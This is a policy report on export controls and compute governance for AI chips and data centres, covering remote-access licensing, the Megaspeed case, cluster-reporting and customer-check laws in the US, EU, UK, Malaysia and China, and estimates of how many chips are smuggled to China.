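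A customer could get around a limit on total operations by moving the job from one provider to the next. That would not work against a limit on capacity, because the customer could use only about 758 chips at each provider and the run would still take a decade. But the customer could rent 700 H200s from each of 43 unconnected providers at once and have about 30,000 in all.

Whether that breaks the rule depends on how BIS defines "linked". It counts data centres together if their networks share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A single training run spread over all 43 sites might meet that definition, although no provider would know about the other 42. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier to divide among sites, because each can hold its own copy and handle its own requests. The rule therefore seems better at preventing one big training run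 than at limiting the total compute a Chinese company can rent.

### How the defence bill would fit in

If Chris McGuire's account to Shepardson and Freifeld is right, the negotiated defence bill would require BIS to license remote access instead of leaving the choice to the agency. BIS might then have to go further than its November rule and cover data centres in the United States, depending on how Congress defines remote access.

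| Measure | Status on 8 December 2026 | Whose use of chips it concerns | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Research proposal from 2023 | Large customers | Make providers verify identities, keep records and report high-risk customers |
| January 2024 rule | Proposed, not in force | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | Require identity checks and reports on large training runs |
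| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Foreign users | Give BIS clear power to require licences for remote access |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Customers suspected of working for US adversaries | Let providers report to the Commerce Department |
| November 2026 rule | In force | Chinese and other restricted companies that use data centres abroad | Require a licence above 12 million TPP |
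| Defence bill | Negotiated text, awaiting votes | Depends on the definition of remote access | Oblige the Commerce Department to require licences |

The measures mostly complement each other. The 2024 proposal covered American providers but not an independent Malaysian one, while the November rule covers the Malaysian provider but probably not a data centre in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could support a rule covering both. To detect a training run split across several providers, an agency would need a central record of how much compute each customer rents in total, and none of these measures would directly create one.

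### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known test of whether suppliers can tell who is using their chips. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating. Johnson cites later reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

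McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout this period, but renting them to Chinese companies was mostly lawful until 19 November 2026. So evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers in 2025 would not by itself prove that anyone broke the law.

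Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. It also said that Megaspeed's owners were all outside China. A Chinese parent company would have triggered a licence requirement. A server maker allegedly placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, which suggests that the server maker had doubts but does not show that Nvidia knew about them.

The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive alleged to have links to Chinese intelligence. China denies those links. Jensen Huang later returned to his post, and *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Congress had begun to examine that decision. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that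 he denies sharing sensitive information and was due to testify again behind closed doors on 10 December.

The relationship raises a fair question about whether Nvidia could judge this customer impartially, but it is weak evidence about where the chips went. Officials also have to explain their delay, since BIS had asked for comments on rented compute three years earlier and its parent department was already investigating Megaspeed by October 2025. The new rule came out only days after Huang resigned.

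The 12 million limit would hardly matter in a case this large. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips. Renting a third of one per cent of them to Chinese companies would exceed the limit if those chips were at one site or at linked sites. The important questions are whether Megaspeed named its customers truthfully and whether Nvidia had reason to doubt what Megaspeed said. Nvidia's site visits could help show whether the chips were still in the building, but an investigator would need customer contracts, payment records and login data to find out who had rented them.

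### What the checks cost and what they gain

The rule has already disrupted trade. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes suppliers and investors as pulling back from anything connected with China.

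Nvidia can probably sell the chips elsewhere while demand is strong, and some projects will resume once companies understand the rule. But a Malaysian operator with a half-finished building and a frozen loan has fewer options. The uncertainty also hurts operators with no Chinese customers, because lenders and suppliers may find it easier to avoid Malaysia than to check each company.

Nvidia had begun to limit these rentals itself. A week before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota counts chips, a provider with 10,000 H200s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what BIS now allows without a licence. A percentage is easy to write into a contract, but it lets Chinese customers rent more chips as providers build more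 data centres.

How much tighter rental rules improve security depends on how Chinese developers respond. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models in China and run them in data centres abroad. Some will buy from Huawei, although its output is still small. Others may turn to smugglers. Patel and colleagues report, based on their data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, equivalent to roughly a million H200s. If that is right, Chinese companies already have a large alternative to renting, and tighter rental rules will make each smuggled chip more valuable. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had already risen to $2.8 million.

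This gives BIS a reason to approve some rentals under its case-by-case review. A Chinese company that rents openly from a licensed provider leaves records, and the provider can cut it off. If the same company used smuggled chips in China, the US government would have far fewer records and much less ability to cut off its access. But if BIS approves too many rentals, the restriction on selling the chips will have little effect. A sensible licence would probably cap the total amount the customer can rent across all providers and require the provider to report any increase.

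The measures differ greatly in how much they intrude on privacy. The November rule mainly requires facts about corporate ownership and the number of chips in use, and a provider can collect both without reading a customer's files. The 2024 proposal would have required personal details from people whose small servers could never train a large model. That might be justified as a way to catch hackers, but it would add almost nothing to the control of AI chips.

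When reporting voluntarily under the Cloud Security Act, a provider could give the government a customer's records on a weak suspicion, perhaps because the customer's employees have Chinese names, and the customer might never find out. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting reports to large rentals, requiring providers to record why they are suspicious, and keeping the contents of customers' files out of reports unless a court approves.

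## What do laws outside export control ask of chip firms and data centres?

Export controls apply when a chip leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. They have little bearing on a company that buys 100,000 chips in Texas and trains a model there. AI safety law could fill that gap, but most of it binds the companies that develop or use AI. Two American measures would also have bound the owners of large computing clusters, but neither is in force. Outside export control, data centres' duties are mostly to keep hackers out and report energy use.

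### Reporting large clusters to the US government

President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. On 11 September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule setting out a permanent reporting procedure. A US company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned, within six months, to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second or to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS.

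The rule counted operations without specifying the number format, which affects how many chips a company could own before reporting. The cluster threshold is about 100,000 H200s if counted in 16-bit operations, but about 50,000 H200s or 22,000 of the newer B200s if counted in 8-bit operations. Because newer chips are faster, the threshold would have covered smaller clusters with each generation unless BIS raised it.

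BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024 and that the work would total 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about two months of one employee's time at each, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 chips.

The proposal was better suited to AI developers than to companies that only rent out hardware. BIS listed question topics that were mainly about models: training plans, who holds the weights, how the company protects them, and the results of safety tests. A cloud provider could answer few of these questions about a customer's model. The proposal also wouldn't have required a cluster's owner to name its customers, though the Commerce Department's separate customer-identification proposal would have covered foreign customers.

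President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. BIS had used the Act for a mandatory survey of AI companies in January 2024, and a president could order another survey without a new law, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act. The power BIS relied on only covers collecting information, so officials could not use it to stop a training run.

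### California's customer check

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have gone further by making cluster operators check their customers. It used the same figure of 10²⁰ operations per second to define a cluster. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and source of payment;
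- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and check again before each later use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties applied to both American and foreign customers. The bill therefore suited the aim of limiting dangerous AI anywhere better than most US measures in this field, which focus on links to China.

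Under the bill, an operator would have had to decide what length of rental to consider, because almost any group of AI chips is "sufficient" to train a very large model if the customer keeps it for long enough. The bill also required operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines but did not specify when they should do so.

A covered model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million at market prices for compute. At $2.50 per chip-hour, training at that scale on H200s costs about $175 million, but if the price fell below about $1.42, the same run would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill let the dollar figure change only with inflation. As prices fell, operators would gradually have been freed from checking customers who were training equally large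 models.

The fines would also have been small. An operator would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The maximum first fine was about 0.03% of the revenue from a $175 million rental. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to comply, which would probably have worried a large cloud provider more than the fines.

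Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. That is a reasonable objection to using compute to decide which models are dangerous, but a weaker one to the duty on cluster operators, who can measure how much compute a customer rents but usually can't tell what the finished model will do.

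### What the later state and federal measures left out

A year later Newsom signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which applies to developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. Lawmakers kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but dropped the duties on private clusters.

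New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It too regulates large developers and does not require their compute suppliers to check customers. Developers may still make new security demands of data centres in either state, but they will do so through their contracts.

The federal chip and cloud bills of 2026 do not restore the lost duties either. The Cloud Security Act would make reports on customers voluntary, while the Remote Access Security Act and the chip measures in the defence bill concern exports and use from abroad. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to submit them for government testing, but would not require whoever supplied the chips to report as well. If an American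 developer trained a very large model on American chips and told nobody, these bills would not require its cloud provider to report it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use AI systems in their work. It also applies to importers and distributors of AI systems. A company that resells Nvidia servers with no AI software on them is not a distributor under the Act, because such servers are not AI systems.

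The EU's AI Act places one duty on companies that supply tools, services or components for AI systems, and the duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to diagnose patients. The supplier must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help needed to comply with the Act. Suppose a Spanish company trains diagnostic software on rented chips. Its technical documentation has to describe the computing resources it used, so it might need usage records from its cloud company. The cloud company would give those records to the Spanish company and has no separate duty to report to a regulator. It is less clear whether the chipmaker also counts as a supplier. The Act's introductory text mentions services for training and testing models, which describes a cloud company better than it describes Nvidia.

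The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation.

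At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If the developer rents the chips, its cloud provider knows how many there are, their peak speed and how long they ran, and may have a good idea of their utilisation. But in the AI Act, the EU chose to make only the developer calculate and report the total, although tax authorities have long found that people report their income more accurately when their employer reports it too.

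This matters less for models that companies release, because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities and demand information from its developer. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A cloud provider's records would be most useful if a developer kept a large model to itself, because that developer would be harder to detect.

The Act comes closest to regulating data centres through its security rules. The developer of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. A developer that rents its compute needs the data centre's help to do this, so it has to write requirements for guards, access and monitoring into the contract. If the data centre broke those terms, the developer, not the data centre, would answer to the Commission.

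### Cybersecurity duties in the EU

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires data-centre operators and cloud providers to manage security risks, including those from their suppliers. They must also warn the national authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, follow up within 72 hours and normally send a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important companies must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

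These duties help protect a model from theft, but they were not written to find dangerous customers. The operator of a cluster in Frankfurt has to report an attack by hackers that shuts it down, but may have nothing to report if a customer uses the cluster to build software for hackers, because this doesn't disrupt the operator's service. NIS2's category of data-centre services also leaves out sites that a company runs only for its own purposes. An AI developer that built its own data centre might therefore avoid rules that would bind a commercial operator with the same machines, unless the developer came under NIS2 for another reason.

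The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU law that binds chip designers most directly. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with a warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they will also have to design products securely and provide security updates. These duties will cover AI chips and servers sold in the EU, including any location-checking software inside them, regardless of who buys the chip or how the buyer uses it.

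### Energy reports

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on their energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable power. At about 10 kilowatts per server, 50 servers with eight H200s each, or 400 chips in total, would reach that level. Reaching the cluster threshold in Biden's order would have taken about 250 times as many H200s.

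A regulator looking for large AI clusters could use these reports as a starting list of sites, which would be more complete than a search of satellite pictures. But the reports don't include customers' names or the number of AI chips, so a data centre that stores bank records can look much like one used to train models. Sites used only for defence are exempt.

The EU has been considering further energy rules. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) describes new governance obligations in an energy roadmap that the Commission published in June 2026, but a roadmap cannot bind companies by itself. According to Arthur Cox's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Implications*, the Commission was preparing a model agreement between data centres, energy companies and public authorities, and might consider legislation later. Euronews' *EU wants more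 data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft on 26 November, and its headline suggests that the Commission is leaning towards voluntary promises.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, is the EU's biggest current proposal for this industry. Its main purpose is to get more data centres built and reduce dependence on American cloud companies. The Commission says three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market.

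The proposal would make public bodies check their cloud providers, which reverses the usual know-your-customer duty. It sets four levels of assurance, as Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains:

- **Level 1** requires the provider to keep its infrastructure and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that it has no duty to tell a foreign government about security flaws that nobody has exploited yet.
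- **Level 2** also requires the staff who run the service to be in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must protect customers from foreign access to their data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
- **Level 3** requires EU ownership and control, with an exception for countries that the Commission recognises as meeting certain conditions.
- **Level 4** removes that exception and requires control over all the software.

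A tourism office could use a level 1 service, while a ministry or hospital might need a higher level after its government had assessed the risks. A service that failed the assessment would have to be replaced within 12 months. Providers could find level 2 difficult to meet because American AI chips remain subject to US export rules after they reach Europe.

Providers could declare their own conformity with level 1. Levels 2 to 4 would require an independent audit, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The European Commission would bar auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, and an auditor would review each approval every year. National authorities could inspect premises and impose fines. These audits would be more independent than the checks BIS has usually required of foreign data centres,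 whose operators write their own inventories. The auditors would examine who controls the provider and where its staff work, but none of the four levels covers what its customers train.

Chip designers would get incentives rather than duties. Public buyers would give bidders credit for using hardware designed or made in the EU, up to a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120, according to Inside Global Tech. Covington's *How the European Commission Aims to Promote the EU Quantum Sector* (2026) describes the use of European chips as one of the criteria that could help a data centre qualify as a "strategic project", which could bring funding and faster permits. Nvidia could sell chips made in Taiwan without breaking any rule, but its customers might score slightly lower in public tenders.

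Operators would benefit from "acceleration zones", where authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on a permit. Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, reports that the two members leading the work in the European Parliament want to add conditions. They propose consulting local people before designating sites, publishing more about environmental effects, and weighing national AI plans against the available electricity and water. Cattan supports these changes and urges the rest of the Parliament to keep them.

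By 8 December, the Council, which represents the member governments, had prepared two sets of amendments but had not made them public. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so the proposal does not yet impose any duties on providers.

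### Data centres as critical infrastructure in the UK

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, which put them in the same group as power stations and water supplies. With the designation, the government promised help in an emergency and closer contact with the security services. The designation does not itself create legal duties for operators.

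The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add duties for data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Those thresholds correspond to about 800 and 8,000 H200s. The bill would therefore cover an AI developer's own large data centre, which NIS2's data-centre category does not. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with a first notice due within 24 hours. Like NIS2, the bill is meant to keep services running and safe from attack, and it would not require operators to ask what their customers are building.

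### Malaysia's permit for American AI chips

Malaysia's measure is also an export control, but under Malaysian law. On 14 July 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American high-performance AI chips through the country needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry relied on a general clause that requires people to give at least 30 days' notice before moving an unlisted item they know or reasonably suspect will be misused. It said it was also considering adding the chips to its list of controlled goods.

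The permit lets Malaysian customs officers stop a shipment of servers under their own law rather than American law. That could help BIS, which has few staff abroad. But the permit is required only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. A company in Johor can receive chips, sell them to another Malaysian company or rent them to a developer in Beijing without a permit. An honest operator may therefore rarely have to apply. A smuggler who repacks servers as ordinary electronics will not apply at all, so the permit's value depends mostly on how many containers customs officers open.

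### China's demands on Nvidia

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and told it to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The regulator cited the country's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but did not publish evidence of a backdoor. The demand had a basis in ordinary product-safety rules, because China's cybersecurity law forbids suppliers from putting malicious programs in their products and requires them to fix and report security flaws.

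It also suited China's policy of replacing American chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. If that is accurate, data-centre operators in China have a much stricter duty over whose chips they install than the EU is proposing, and it was imposed through unpublished guidance that a foreign supplier would struggle to challenge.

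### The measures compared

Of the laws and proposals in the table, only the first two would have given a government regular information, for AI safety purposes, about large clusters or the people renting them.

| Law or measure | Firm bound | Duty | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Owners of very large clusters, and developers | Report clusters, training plans and safety tests | National defence and AI safety | Revoked January 2025; BIS never finalised its rule |
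| California SB 1047 | Cluster operators, and developers | Check large customers, keep records, be able to shut down machines | AI safety | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers | Publish safety information and report incidents | AI safety | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Similar to SB 53 | AI safety | Signed; due to take effect January 2027 |
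| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers; some suppliers to high-risk systems | Manage risks; suppliers must help the provider comply | Safety and fundamental rights | In force; duties start in stages |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud providers and data-centre operators | Manage security risks and report incidents | Cybersecurity | In force through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products, including chips and servers | Report exploited flaws; later, secure design and updates | Cybersecurity | Reporting since September 2026; main duties from December 2027 |
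| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Report energy and water use every year | Energy policy | In force |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Cloud providers that serve public bodies | Meet an assurance level, with audits above level 1 | Independence from foreign providers | Proposed June 2026; under negotiation |
| UK critical infrastructure status | Data-centre operators | None from the designation; the 2025 bill would add security and reporting duties | Continuity of essential services | Designated September 2024; bill introduced November 2025 |
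| Malaysian strategic trade permit | Anyone moving US AI chips out of or through Malaysia | Give notice and obtain a permit | Preventing diversion | Announced July 2025, with immediate effect |
| Chinese summons over the H20 | Nvidia | Explain alleged backdoors and supply documents | Cybersecurity and data protection | Issued July 2025; Nvidia denies any backdoor |

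## Why are these duties hard to enforce?

One fairly small agency, BIS, has to police a trade that happens largely outside the United States. The clearest measure of how well enforcement works is the number of restricted chips that still reach China. Nobody has counted them, but three groups have published estimates, each with a median above 100,000.

### How many chips get through

In a 2023 study of possible smuggling routes, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that buyers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. That now looks too low, because CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

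The later estimate comes from a model of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large lots from a server maker or chip designer, and divert some of them. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values and drew from those ranges many times by computer. The totals ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

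ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public, so a single case raised the result by 30%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. The export-side estimate starts with public allegations that chips left legitimate channels, discounts them because some may be false, and scales the result up for undiscovered cases. The China-side estimate multiplies the likely number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The export-side method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the China-side method about 700,000. A weighted blend gave 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in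 China and 3% of the world's.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, by chip count | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI, by computing power | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

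Tavenner cites an estimate of "over 450,000" advanced chips for 2024 and 2025, which fits Epoch AI's chip count. ChinaTalk's total is almost the same number, but it measures computing power, counting a newer B200 as about two and a half H100s. The two groups' estimates therefore differ by more than they appear to. Where they do agree, the agreement is weak evidence, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about vendors.

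All the estimates depend on a guess about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's list of allegations comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nine-tenths of that is from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the Megaspeed figure is based on the difference. The missing 50,000 could be in China or in a warehouse that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

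Epoch AI then assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted compute is detected, with a median of 25%. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the true total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and two million at 10%. Better modelling can't narrow that range much without new facts about undetected cases.

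Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $400,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. But the records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as shipment through Singapore, and not every server contains AI chips.

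C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched individual shipment records and found 50 consignments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the customs gap. Either the larger estimates are far too high or public documents omit nearly all of the smuggling. C4ADS believes its own count is too low. This seems right, since CNAS describes smugglers labelling their shipments as tea or toys, and those shipments won't appear in a search for Nvidia chips.

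### A small agency and a long trail

BIS had $87 million for export enforcement in fiscal year 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony to Congress by the official in charge of that work. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

The agency has grown since then. Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, with 25 officials stationed abroad. Axios (2025) reported 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. Kessler asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad in 2027, which only Congress can grant. He said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

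BIS may lack more than money. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs, although its funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. An agency that plans its staffing one year at a time will struggle to train hundreds of new investigators, some of whom need to understand both chip design and Malaysian company law.

In an end-use check, an official visits a buyer before or after a shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. The dozen officers abroad did about 88% of all the checks, or around 135 each, covering every kind of controlled product.

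One visit can cover a hall with thousands of chips, so it would be misleading to compare 1,840 checks directly with the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025. But officers have to know which hall to visit, and each resale makes that harder. If a distributor splits 100 servers among five resellers, and each reseller sells to four customers, the servers end up at 20 sites. At 135 checks a year, one officer would need about eight weeks to visit them all, and some of the servers might move in the meantime. CNAS has proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip, which would at least give officers a current list of addresses.

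BIS has also managed some of its existing checks badly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. It also found that managers had not made sure anyone carried out the open checks the auditors reviewed. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. More officers would help BIS check more exports, but it would also need to act on the results.

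US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to go to China. Reuters revealed this, citing two people with direct knowledge, and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes its report. Unlike a paper record, a tracker can follow a server through several resales without anyone's cooperation. But agents must already suspect the shipment, and they lose a tracker hidden in the packaging when someone repacks the server, as the logistics firm in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

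### Chips that never enter the United States

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS claim authority over a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, but American officers have to persuade someone else to stop the shipment. At American ports, officers can stop goods themselves, and BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025.

American investigators also have less power over people and documents abroad. An American court can order a company in Texas to hand over its emails, and agents can arrest its manager. If the company is in Johor, investigators usually need help from Malaysian officials, and they cannot arrest a suspect in China. This probably affects which cases become public. Several of the best-known prosecutions involve an American manufacturer, American residents or servers assembled in the United States. A scheme with none of these would be harder to detect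 and charge.

### What host governments will do

American officials asked Malaysia in early 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Fortune (2025) reported that the trade minister had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. Malaysia introduced a permit for moving American AI chips that July.

A host government enforces its own law and may find that nobody has broken it. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into reports that Chinese engineers had flown to the country with hard drives full of data to train models on rented Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that American officials were worried about Chinese access to restricted chips, but the ministry was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, and renting out a server generally doesn't break it.

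Malaysia also earns money from the data centres and trades heavily with both the United States and China, so it has reasons both to cooperate and to go slowly. BIS can offer easier access to chips or threaten to withhold them. BIS says recent trade agreements with several countries include commitments to match US controls and coordinate on enforcement, but its annual report still describes a lack of alignment with allies in some areas, most of all over chipmaking equipment.

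### When Chinese law points the other way

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China. A broker in Shenzhen can therefore advertise openly, and only the people who bring the chips out of other countries need to hide. This helps to explain why journalists found sellers so easily. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips.

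Chinese law can also stop a willing company from helping an American investigation. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official permission. Another law from the same year lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. The United States could therefore penalise a server maker with a large business in China for supplying a customer, but if the company stopped and explained why too openly, it could be sued in China.

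These laws matter more now that BIS approves some H200 sales to China. The buyer's promises about its security and remote users are useful as long as the Chinese government tolerates them. If that government opposed an investigation, BIS could not rely on the promises and could only refuse the buyer's next licence.

### Shell companies and proof of knowledge

Setting up a company costs far less than investigating one. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI developer that rented servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore began to watch the trade more closely, the Malaysian data centre asked the developer to register a local company instead. The rental was probably lawful at the time, but a smuggler can also switch to a new company within days, while the US government usually adds a company to the Entity List only after a long investigation.

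Large importers can also have unclear ownership. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership through a network of companies and found owners who may have ties to China, but could not determine whether they do. Smaller buyers use middlemen. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips through companies without proper credentials, usually as one item in a contract worth millions of dollars.

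When investigators do find the companies, BIS can fine a seller without proving what each person knew. For a criminal conviction, however, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which means roughly that they knew the conduct was against the law. Red flags are useful evidence but rarely enough, because a salesperson can say they saw a customer's rapid growth as a good sign.

Private messages are often better proof. Gerut (2026) drew on such messages in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* to describe how networks supply both China and Russia. Investigators usually obtain them by seizing a phone or persuading a participant to cooperate, and both are easier when someone involved is in the United States.

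Proving a case against a company further up the chain is even harder. US officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). Poor checking can mean that a company chose not to look, or only that it was careless. Epoch AI cites a report about a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was large enough to require a site visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. An engineer checking cables and cooling may learn very little about who owns the building, and a prosecutor would have to show that the engineer learned more.

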